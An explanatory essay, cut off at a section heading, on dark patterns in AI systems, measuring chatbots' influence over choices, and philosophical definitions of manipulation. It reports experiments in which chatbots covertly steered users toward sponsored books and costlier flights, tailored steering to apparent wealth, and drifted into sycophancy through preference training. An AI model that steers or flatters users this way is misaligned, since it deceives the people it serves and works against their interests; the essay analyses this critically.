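# Dark patterns in AI systems: influence over decisions as a concern beside accuracy, robustness and bias

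## What a dark pattern is, and what changes when an AI system produces it

A dark pattern is a design feature that steers people towards choices they might not otherwise make, against their interests or autonomy, and usually to the benefit of whoever runs the product. The term comes from web design, where common examples are pre-ticked boxes and subscriptions that take one click to start but require a phone call to cancel. AI systems now do much of what web pages used to do. People ask a chatbot which flight to book, let a shopping assistant narrow down a catalogue, confide in a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner) and watch whatever a video feed plays next. Any of these systems can influence a decision without making a false statement.

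In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026, since superseded. The researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random. Sponsorship therefore carried no information about which book would suit whom, and an assistant working only for the reader would have led them to a sponsored title about one time in five. When the search page put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of readers picked one, close to that rate. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, without telling the readers, 61.2% did.

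The chatbots embellished but seldom made things up. Fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The descriptions differed more in warmth and attention. Sponsored books got superlatives and about 67 extra words, while the alternatives got a flat line or two and, very often, a caveat. A reader could be told that one novel is gripping and just her sort of thing, and that another "may feel slow to some readers", without hearing anything false. Conversations with more hedging about the alternatives were also more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation, because the amount of hedging was left to the models.

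Only 22.3% of the readers in this group reported noticing any bias. They also did not seem unhappy with the book they got, so if something went wrong, it is hard to find it in the book itself. When offered a dollar instead, they kept the book about as often as everyone else, and the share who kept it fell by only about 5 points after they learned what the chatbot had been doing.

### Where the term comes from

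Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and founded a website to name and catalogue such designs, according to his biography on the site (Deceptive Patterns, *Dr Harry Brignull*). He described a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things", and stressed that these designs were deliberate.

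Academic definitions began close to that and then broadened beyond deception. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) collected 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and the news. They defined dark patterns as deceptive functions that designers build using knowledge of human psychology and that do not serve the user's best interest. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) defined them as designs that benefit an online service by "coercing, steering, or deceiving" users into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose otherwise. They sent an automated browser through about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances, spread across roughly 11% of the sites. These figures are lower bounds, because the software read only text and ignored colour and layout.

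Mathur's *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions from research, regulators and legislation and finds no element common to all of them. Eight include the designer's intention, and another eight don't mention the designer. The paper does find a shared concern in the literature with choice architecture, meaning how options are arranged for a person, including which ones appear, in what order, with what default and in what words. A dark pattern either changes the set of options, for instance by making one tiresome to reach, or controls the information the person has about them.

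A design can be a dark pattern without containing a lie. Some countdown timers do deceive shoppers. Shops often put one next to a discount, and over 40% of those in the 2019 crawl either reset when they reached zero or made no difference to the offer. But the cookie banner on the news site HuffPost had an "OK" button for accepting tracking and put refusal behind a sequence of seven screens, and everything on those screens could be accurate. Confirmshaming, Brignull's name for guilting people into a choice, is also done openly, as when the button for declining a discount reads "No thanks, I like paying full price". *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* points out that several of the best-known patterns are "entirely truthful" in this way and so fall outside the definitions that their discoverers gave.

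A definition that required a lie would let most of the e-book conversations through. One that required a scheming designer would cause trouble too, for reasons that have to do with how AI systems come to behave as they do. (Whether manipulation in general requires intent is a dispute among philosophers, and legal definitions are narrower again.)

### What a language model changes

A recommender system ranks items for each person, mostly by predicting from past behaviour what that person will click, watch or buy. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes replies by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers usually then apply preference training, in which people rate or compare the model's answers, or a second model imitates their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The operator, the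 company that deploys the model in a product, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the user normally never sees.

A cookie banner looks much the same to everyone, and a researcher can take a screenshot of it. The 2019 crawl worked because shopping sites use similar wording. Many confirmshaming buttons begin with "No thanks", so software could group similar phrases for an expert to review. A chatbot composes each answer on the spot, and the steering is in the phrasing. Two shoppers who ask the same question may never see the same sentence, and neither sees how a neutral adviser might have described the other options.

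The steering can also vary with the person. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested favouring certain airlines whose ticket sales earned the operator a commission. A customer then asked the model to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it in 64% of cases when details in the request suggested a well-off customer and in 49% when they suggested a poorer one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. The scenario treats the flights as equal apart from price, so a richer customer who followed the recommendation would get nothing for the extra money, even if they minded the higher fare less.

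In the same experiment, every model read the same kind of suggestion in its system prompt, yet Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight 28% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 83%. The prompt cannot explain a gap that large. The developers' training choices presumably do, though it is unlikely that anyone at either company decided how often the model should oversell a flight. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) argue that a dark pattern in a chatbot can emerge from the model's behaviour without any designer intending to deceive. They add that companies are still responsible, because platforms differ in which patterns they show, and those differences often result from choices about the system.

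One change helps users, who can ask a chatbot to rearrange its answer but can't do the same with a cookie banner. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a rerun of the flight experiments on twelve models, in which a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the tilt towards sponsored options in every model, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful. Users also have to suspect something before they would think to make the request, and few of the e-book readers did.

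### Interface, output and objective

Steering in an AI product can come from the interface, the model's output, or the objective the company optimises the system for. It helps to distinguish these because fixing one may not fix the others.

The interface is everything around the model's words, such as buttons, defaults and the order of items on the screen. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break after a long session. A large black button reads "Keep chatting", while the option to leave is a line of small plain text, "This was helpful", which hardly looks like an exit. This is a conventional dark pattern in a chatbot's interface, and a designer could fix it quickly.

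The output is what the model writes. The e-book experiment included a chatbot that placed sponsored books first in its row of suggestions but described every book neutrally. With this version, 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored book, which was not statistically distinguishable from the search page's 22.4%. Adding the instruction to persuade, with the screen unchanged, raised the share to 61.2%. In this setting, wording therefore explained nearly all of the increase and position very little. However, the books were cheap and the chatbot retrieved only five at a time, and position may well matter more in a long list.

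The objective is the quantity that training or product testing pushes up. A video feed tuned for viewing time will learn to serve videos that keep people up past midnight if those videos hold their attention, even if no one instructed it to. Similarly, people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so preference training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Joshi and colleagues also point to research in which preference training led models to recommend products more warmly than the models' internal assessments warranted.

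Product testing can also lead to dark patterns, though less obviously. Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give random groups of customers different versions of a feature and keep the version that sells more. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, points out that such a test records the same success whether a message led the traveller to a better trip or to a worse one with a higher commission. A firm that keeps the winners of many such tests could end up with an assistant that steers customers, even though nobody asked for one. The firm would see only rising sales, and deleting a line from the system prompt would not remove the steering.

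### Four words that evaluators use

People who test AI systems have settled terms for what can go wrong, and influence over decisions doesn't fit neatly among them. Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that match a correct reference answer. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the input changes, for example with a misspelt question, unfamiliar data or a prompt written to cause errors. Bias here means unequal treatment or error across groups of people, as when face recognition fails more often on people with darker skin. It differs from cognitive bias, a systematic tendency in human judgement such as sticking with a default, which Mathur and colleagues found that many dark patterns rely on. Safety is the most loosely defined of the four terms. Evaluators mostly use it to mean that a system refuses to help with serious harm, such as building a weapon, and keeps refusing when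 a user tries to persuade it.

### A catalogue of chatbot patterns

In May 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology published a report by Joshi and colleagues that sorts 37 dark patterns into five groups. The patterns could apply to chatbots, both general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika. The counts below treat paired names, such as auto-play and infinite scroll, as two patterns.

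| Group | Patterns | An example in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | The chatbot promises to keep a secret that company staff may be able to read |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | An app advertises a companion that "truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | A reply ends with a teaser for the next reply |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | The chatbot hints at neglect when the user says goodbye |
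| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | 9 | A paid product suggestion carries no label |

The list comes from a literature review. The team gathered hundreds of patterns that researchers had already described for websites, games, robots and other technologies, and kept those that could carry over to a chatbot. They then worked out what each would look like in a chatbot and searched current products for examples. Some examples come from press reports and lawsuits, and others from single conversations the team had with a chatbot. The team warns that another conversation might go differently.

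The method identifies a wide range of possible patterns but cannot show how common they are. The report's closing remark that its findings point to the "prevalence" of some patterns therefore goes beyond the evidence. At least one entry is hypothetical. The team had not yet seen a chatbot demand payment to avoid losing something the user already had, such as stored memories. They also had no evidence of companies timing advertisements to users' low moments.

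The scheme is also very broad. It counts hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with confidence, as a dark pattern, although an invented fact need not push anyone towards a particular option and is better treated as a failure of accuracy. It lists ChatGPT's offer to help interpret a user's lab results under "safety blackmail", even though the chatbot advised leaving out names and ID numbers. It places requests for room dimensions, after a question about furniture, under a pattern for extracting personal data, though a good human adviser might well have asked the same thing. The report does accept that users may want some of these features, such as role-play and game-like rewards, and it condemns only a few outright, such as sneaky purchases and playing on users' guilt. Finding out how often chatbots do any of this requires repeated testing of many models, which is the purpose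 of benchmarks such as DarkBench.

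## Why tests of accuracy, robustness and bias miss influence over decisions

Tests of accuracy, robustness and bias examine what a system produces. Evaluators compare its answers with the truth, with its answers to altered inputs, or across groups of people. They do not usually check whether changing the system's design changes what people choose. So a system can pass all these tests and still steer the decisions of everyone who uses it.

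Suppose a booking assistant offers two flights to the same city on the same day, one for $600 and one for $1,300. The more expensive flight leaves at 9 a.m. instead of 6 a.m. and includes a checked bag, and the operator earns a commission on it. The assistant states every price, time and baggage rule correctly. It also writes a warm paragraph about arriving rested on the $1,300 flight, and describes the other as the basic option for people who don't mind an early alarm.

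A fact-checker compares each claim with the airlines' data and finds no errors. A robustness tester misspells the request, rephrases it and translates it into French, and gets the same recommendation every time. A bias tester changes the customer's name, age and apparent income, and the recommendation still doesn't change. Then a researcher gives a randomly chosen half of the customers a plain table instead of the assistant, with the same facts about both flights in the same order. Of the customers who see the table, 20% buy the $1,300 flight, compared with 55% of those who talk to the assistant.

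The tilt even helps the assistant on the tests of robustness and bias. The assistant looks robust because the tilt persists through every rewording, and fair because the tilt is the same for every customer.

An answer can also leave out a relevant option without containing any errors. If a third airline flies the route for $450 and the assistant never mentions it, no sentence in the reply is false. Jain (2024), in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, a commentary for the Hertie School, observes that people who get a set of options rarely ask what the set leaves out. An evaluator could catch the omission by comparing the reply with a full list of flights, but not by checking the assistant's claims one by one.

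### Influence as a difference between two designs

The comparison that these tests lack is easy to write down:

Influence on option *a* = P(choose *a* | design tested) − P(choose *a* | reference design)

Here P(choose *a* | design tested) is the probability that a person using the tested design picks option *a*. Researchers estimate it from the share of people who do. For the $1,300 flight, the influence is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, or 35 percentage points. The price difference is $700, so the assistant adds 0.35 × $700 = $245 to what the average customer pays.

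The 35 points are a net figure. If the assistant steered nobody away from the more expensive flight, it changed the decisions of 35 customers in every 100, or about 44% of the 80 who would otherwise have bought the cheaper one. If it also steered a few customers from the more expensive flight to the cheaper one, it changed more than 35 decisions. Nobody can tell which customers were influenced, because each saw only one design. For the same reason, a transcript of a single conversation can't establish influence, even if it looks suspicious.

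The $245 is extra spending, not quite a loss. The customers who paid $700 more got a later start and a checked bag, which they presumably valued.

The result also depends heavily on the reference design. Suppose 50% of visitors to an ordinary travel website, with promoted fares at the top, buy the more expensive flight. Measured against that website, the assistant's influence is only 5 points. The 35 points are the effect of replacing an even-handed display with the assistant, and the 5 points are the effect of replacing the website with it, so a figure for influence means very little without its reference design. An evaluator can look up the right answer to a question about a fare, but has to choose a reference design and defend the choice, especially if no design is neutral.

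### Where the criteria overlap

Ordinary tests sometimes catch steering. If the assistant steers a user by writing that two seats remain at this price when there are forty, a fact-checker will find the false statement. A robustness tester who happened to include a request for a table among the rewordings might also see the recommendation change, as it did in the rerun of the flight-booking tests.

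Of the three concerns, bias overlaps most with influence over decisions. A bias audit would flag the 15-point gap that Wu and colleagues found in how often well-off and poorer customers got the sponsored recommendation, but not the fact that even the poorer customers got it about half the time.

How much this matters depends on how the operator closes the gap between groups. Suppose the invented assistant's customers fall into two equal groups, and 70% of the richer group and 40% of the poorer group buy the $1,300 flight, compared with 20% of each group with the table. The overall share is still 55%, and the average influence is still 35 points. The operator could tone down the pitch to richer customers until 40% of each group buy the flight, which would cut the average influence to 20 points. It could instead push poorer customers harder until 70% of each group buy it, which would raise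 the average influence to 50 points. Both versions would get the same clean result in the bias audit.

An audit of purchases can also show a disparity that the assistant did not create. Richer travellers may buy more expensive flights more often whatever the design. Suppose 30% of them do so when choosing from the table, compared with 10% of poorer travellers. If an assistant raises both rates by 35 points, to 65% and 45%, the audit will show a 20-point gap, even though the assistant influenced both groups equally. To find out whether the assistant steers one group more than the other, the auditor has to calculate its influence on each group separately.

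### The missing interface

In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) argue that evaluations of AI systems, though useful, leave out the interface through which most people use these systems. Fairness audits of decision aids change a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Studies of polarisation set up fake accounts and record what a feed recommends to them. Safety benchmarks check whether a language model avoids undesirable content.

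They propose a model called DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems), which borrows from the engineering of feedback systems such as central heating. A thermostat decides, a heater acts on the room, and a sensor reports the temperature back to the thermostat. In DECAI, the AI occupies the thermostat's place and the user the room's, while the interface does the work of both heater and sensor. In simplified notation, one round of interaction has three steps:

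- Shown output = f(output, A(d₁))
- Recorded input = g(input, A(d₂))
- Next output = h(output, α × recorded input)

Here d₁ and d₂ are design features, such as a layout or a button. A(d) is how strongly a feature pushes for or against an action, on a scale from demanding it, through encouraging, allowing and discouraging it, to refusing it. The coefficient α sets how much the user's reaction affects what comes next. A conventional test examines the output, but the user responds to the output as the interface shows it, and the system learns from a response that has passed through the interface again.

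One hypothetical example is a video feed modelled on TikTok, where the user has to open the share menu or press and hold the screen to find the "not interested" button. The example assumes that most young users never find it. If a teenager watches a video about dieting that she dislikes, the system records only that she watched it, and may show her more like it.

Accuracy tests are a particular problem because developers commonly judge a recommender by how well it predicts what people will watch or click. If the design makes watching easy and objecting hard, people will watch more of what the system predicted, and this steering can raise its measured accuracy.

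Tests of decision aids can also miss their influence. An auditor may find that a criminal risk score has equal error rates across groups without learning how closely judges follow it. Jain notes that judges may feel pressured to conform to such a score. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research in which the way an AI system's explanations were presented led decision-makers to place unwarranted trust in biased predictions, giving the predictions more influence without making them any worse.

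The paper is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for showing how much harm interfaces do. It rests on a review of 27 articles, and its account of the video feed is a set of hypotheses for others to test. Only about a quarter of the articles discuss long-term effects, and only briefly, so they offer little support for the feedback loop, which is what DECAI adds. The evidence is better for the basic claim that design matters even when the model stays the same. In one experiment in the review, researchers told people that an AI had good, evil or neutral motives, and this changed how people perceived and used an identical model.

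The review also excluded work on AI manipulation unrelated to interface design. It covers language that makes a system seem human, but mostly not sales pitches in plain prose. In the e-book experiment, the pitch accounted for nearly all of the effect and the screen for very little. A tester who added the interface but still examined only the system would have missed that effect. More generally, tests that examine only the system leave out the person who makes the choice.

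### Accuracy measured against the user's own aims

A critic could reply that the fact-checker used too narrow a standard. The customer wanted a suitable flight, so recommending a $1,300 seat to a thrifty traveller is a wrong answer. If so, evaluators need better reference answers rather than a new criterion.

An evaluator can mark some recommendations as errors. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight at any time of day, recommending a $1,300 flight when a cheaper one is available is an error. So is recommending any option that is worse than another in every respect the customer cares about.

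The problem is harder to detect when the customer just asks for a good flight on Tuesday. One in five people who chose from the table bought the more expensive flight, so it is right for some customers, and an evaluator who reads a single recommendation can't tell whether this customer is one of them. The problem shows only across many customers, when 55 in 100 buy a flight that 20 would have picked from the table.

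Asking customers about their aims is of limited help, because a conversation can change their aims as well as their choices. Someone who began by wanting to save money may read two paragraphs about how miserable early departures are and then sincerely report that comfort comes first. The evaluator can record the aims beforehand, but that would penalise an assistant that gave the customer a good reason to reconsider, such as the fact that no trains run to the airport before six.

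A test of fit also can't detect steering when several options suit the user about equally well. The readers whom a chatbot had steered towards sponsored books kept them about as often as other readers kept theirs. By that measure the recommendations were fine, but the chatbot had moved a large share of the choices to the sellers who were supposedly paying.

Accuracy could be defined more broadly to include how well people's choices fit their aims. An evaluator could record people's aims, let some of them choose with the assistant and others from the table, score how well each final choice fits the earlier aims, and subtract one group's average from the other's. This would be a good test, arguably better than counting purchases. But it uses the influence formula with fit in place of choice, and it still needs two designs and a group of people, so it measures influence even if it is called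 a test of accuracy.

### Good advice also changes decisions

Influence can help customers. Suppose the cheaper flight requires changing airports in London with two hours between planes, and the table omits this. An assistant that mentions it might well move 35% of customers to the more expensive flight, and they would be glad to have been told. The formula would still give 35 points, as before, even though the influence helped them.

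A high error rate counts against a system more or less by definition, but a high influence figure only shows that there is something to explain. Evaluators then have to ask who gains from the shift in decisions, what caused it, and whether the people affected would object if they knew. They can't answer these questions from the figure alone, which may be part of why influence has not become a routine test score.

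*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), an account of research at Google DeepMind, contrasts rational persuasion with harmful manipulation. Rational persuasion uses facts and evidence to help people choose in line with their own interest, while harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". An AI that explains a medical decision is a clear case of rational persuasion, and one that frightens the patient into a bad decision is a clear case of manipulation.

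These definitions cover both how people are influenced and what results, and commercial steering often combines the two in other ways. The booking assistant selects true facts and costs many customers $700 for benefits they would not have chosen to buy. The e-book chatbot used warmth and faint praise, and its readers ended up with books they were content to keep. Neither matches King's description of rational persuasion, and calling either one a trick that leads people into harm would be a stretch.

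The research behind King's article does measure influence, by comparing people who talked to an AI with people who did the same task without one. Its nine studies had more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some of the AIs had explicit instructions to manipulate. They were least effective on health topics, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. King warns that this may not hold outside the laboratory. If it does, testing a model in one domain cannot show that it is harmless in others, since an assistant that has little effect on people's choice of vitamins might still affect their choice of investments.

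### Official lists of criteria

Influence over users' choices is missing or nearly missing from the best-known official lists of what a good AI system should be. In the European Union's AI Act, *Article 15* (European Commission) covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants. It applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products.

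Two of the article's requirements come close to covering influence over decisions, but both protect the system's performance and treat people as a source of problems for it. Systems must withstand errors and faults that arise from "their interaction with natural persons". Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs, much as in the video feed. The article's use of "manipulate" also concerns the system's performance, since the word refers to attacks on training data.

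The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices in a separate article, but it does not treat manipulation as an aspect of performance that developers must measure and declare, as they must with accuracy. There may be room to add this later. Under the article on accuracy and robustness, the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

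The American list is longer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system works reliably and safely, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and limits harmful bias. It is also transparent, with someone accountable for it, and people can understand how it reaches its results. Human autonomy comes up as part of privacy, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software developers.

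An evaluator could classify some steering under these headings, for example by treating a hidden commission as a failure of transparency. But a system could disclose the commission, explain its recommendation and protect the customer's data, and still sell the $1,300 flight to 55% of people. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is under revision. The changes the White House ordered in July 2025, which include deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, would not fill this gap.

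### Harmful manipulation in safety frameworks

Safety evaluation seems better suited to the problem, because it now explicitly includes manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies building the most capable models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

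Large developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for and how they will respond. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and it remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the European code and a Californian law, also has a category called harmful manipulation.

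| Framework | What it covers | Severity | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Signatories set their own thresholds |
| Google | Systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | One exploratory threshold |
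| OpenAI | Influence operations, election interference and similar coordinated campaigns | Severe harm, for example over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Exploratory, with no risk tiers |

The booking assistant would probably not trigger any of them. At $245 a customer, reaching $1 billion would take about 4.1 million bookings, and the total would come from millions of small purchases rather than a single incident. Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm, and a travel company that earns commission is not obviously a threat actor.

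The European code comes closest to covering commercial steering, and a company could read it that way. It singles out long conversations and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect", a description that fits the e-book experiment fairly well. A popular shopping assistant also reaches a large population. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four the code names, and its examples include risks to economic security and public mental health.

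But the code binds model providers, and the instruction to favour a sponsored flight usually comes from the operator. Signatories must consider the reasonably foreseeable ways others may build their models into products, but the travel company itself has no duties under the code.

In one respect, the code supports the argument for a separate criterion. Its list of model tendencies that can create serious risk has separate entries for manipulating or deceiving, producing misinformation, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Its drafters evidently did not think a test for one would cover the others.

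It is unclear how firmly the category is established. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy under which it tests for the most severe risks, and said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. OpenAI later brought the category back in the document it wrote for regulators, where it says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluations before release.

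Anthropic has a similar division. As of July 2026, its compliance framework covered harmful manipulation, while the thresholds it listed for its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy concerned chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Legal requirements, more than the companies' own ranking of dangers, seem to keep manipulation on these lists. Google is a partial exception because its manipulation threshold is in its main safety framework. Google attributes its choice of risk areas to early research, but *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' policies, found no description of a formal method behind that choice.

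Google's threshold counts only harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. That is a sensible baseline for judging whether a new technology makes fraud or propaganda worse, but a lenient one for a product that gives advice. If travel websites already sell the more expensive flight to half their visitors, an assistant that sells it to 45% counts as an improvement, even if 25% of its customers bought a flight they would not have picked from a plain table.

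## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

A warning about a change of airports and a sales pitch can shift travellers' decisions by the same amount. To judge the shift, evaluators need to know how the system produced it as well as how large it was. Philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about what separates manipulation from other kinds of influence. They mostly had human manipulators in mind, and some of their answers fit AI systems badly.

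### Five ways to influence the choice of a pension fund

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant that helps them choose between two pension funds. The index fund copies the stock market and charges 0.2% a year. The managed fund employs people to pick shares and charges 1.2%. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on the managed fund. If both funds grow by 5% a year before charges, $10,000 left alone for thirty years becomes about $40,800 in the index fund and $30,600 in the managed one. An employee, Dana, asks which to choose.

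Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons that she can examine and then accept or reject. For example, the assistant could show Dana the calculation above, or argue for the managed fund with sound evidence that the fund lost less in past crashes.

A nudge is a change to the choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their costs. One example is a form with the index fund already ticked. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, wanted to help people choose better, but the definition also covers defaults that may not do so, such as a form with the managed fund already ticked.

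Deception gives someone a false belief. The assistant could falsely tell Dana that the managed fund beats the market every year, or mention only the two years when it did.

Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. The employer might threaten to stop its contributions unless Dana picks the managed fund. She would still understand her situation and could explain afterwards why she gave in.

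Now suppose that Dana once told the assistant that her father ran out of money at seventy. Just before comparing the funds, the assistant mentions him, then describes the managed fund as the one with "someone watching over it". Everything it writes is true, both funds remain available, and neither box is ticked in advance. Most people would probably call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so.

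### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and they do it better when they tailor their approach to one person, but the influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation. By this definition, the assistant manipulates Dana because she takes the remark about her father as sympathy and doesn't know about the commission.

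The article illustrates the point with two cases. In the first, friends who know that you love martinis but shouldn't drink parade the finest ones in front of you. You can see what they are doing, so if you give in, the decision is still yours. In the second, friends who want you to stay sober post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink, unaware of their plan. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation, even though it leads to the better decision. Their account can therefore cover the readers whom a chatbot steered towards books they were happy to keep.

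Sunstein has objected that it is unclear what a person must know for an influence not to be hidden. Few smokers could explain the psychology behind the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions, and smokers correctly assume that health officials want to discourage them from smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, the influence would have been hidden. Similarly, Dana does not need to know how fear affects judgement, but she assumes that her employer's pension assistant is on her side.

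Open influence is harder to explain on this account. Suppose the assistant tells Dana about the commission and adds that it will now mention her father, because worried people tend to pick the managed fund. It then mentions him, and she feels the old dread and picks the managed fund. Susser and colleagues would have to say that she either couldn't resist, and so was coerced, or could have resisted and merely acted on bad reasons. Coercion seems the wrong word, since both funds were still on offer. It is fair to say she acted on a bad reason, but the assistant set out to make her do that.

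The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) uses guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure to question the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. People usually notice these tactics and still call them manipulative. If manipulation had to be hidden, an operator could escape the charge by adding a notice that changed nobody's choice. The definition remains popular in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

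### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to adjusting a person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A person acts manipulatively when trying to move someone else away from these ideals.

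One example is close to Dana's case. Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack reminds her of it while they discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, so that her anxiety will make her give in. The danger to her job is real but irrelevant to the holidays. Noggle's account also covers influence that the target can see, such as Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness, so Dana's assistant would still be manipulating her even after full disclosure.

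Whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move someone, not on the technique. Describing starving children in vivid detail is moral persuasion if the aim is to make someone as sad as the facts warrant. An adviser who mentions Dana's father because he sincerely thinks she is saving too little isn't manipulating her either.

Noggle measures the ideals by the influencer's own beliefs, just as whether someone is lying depends on what the speaker believes. The philosopher Gillian Brock pointed out to him the awkward result that, on this view, an advertiser who plays on people's emotions but sincerely believes in the product does not manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this and adds that such advertising may be wrong for other reasons.

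The result is even more awkward for AI systems. A sales team that has convinced itself the managed fund is good could write the same system prompt as a cynical team, and Dana would read the same words. The model may have no view of how worried she should be. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) calls theories like Noggle's influencer-centred, but it is not obvious who the influencer is when a language model is involved.

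### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an action manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. Disclosure may therefore not help Dana, because if she decides out of dread, she isn't deliberating, however much she knows about the commission.

The difficulty with Sunstein's definition of manipulation is the word "sufficiently". Sunstein allows that manipulating a kidnapper might be justified to rescue the victim. Susser and colleagues reply that if engaging the kidnapper's judgement so little was justified, it was presumably sufficient, so by Sunstein's definition nobody manipulated the kidnapper. Sunstein could answer that "sufficiently" refers to what good deliberation needs, not to what an emergency permits. But he would then need to say how much deliberation a given decision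 requires, such as the choice of a pension fund.

A long conversation causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant spends half an hour with Dana, asks about her plans, invites her objections and answers each one with accurate but one-sided evidence. She may think harder about her pension than ever before, but she is reasoning from slanted material. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar view held by the philosopher Massimo Renzo, that manipulators typically exploit people's ability to reason instead of bypassing it. Sunstein describes manipulation as trickery, including hiding crucial information, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a recent summary of his ideas. That description would cover the half-hour conversation, but it also brings his view closer to the hidden-influence account.

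Barnhill (2016), in a commentary on Sunstein, accepts that manipulation sometimes undermines reflection, but points to responses that properly involve no deliberation. Affection is a plausible example, since few people deliberate about whom to be fond of. A companion app could therefore exploit a user's fondness without displacing any deliberation.

Each definition fails on a different case, so evaluators may do better with another of Barnhill's suggestions, quoted in the encyclopedia entry. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether it is objectionable. In Dana's case, the features include an undisclosed commission, a fear that has no bearing on which fund is better, and one-sided evidence. An auditor can look for each of these without first choosing a definition.

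### If no design is neutral

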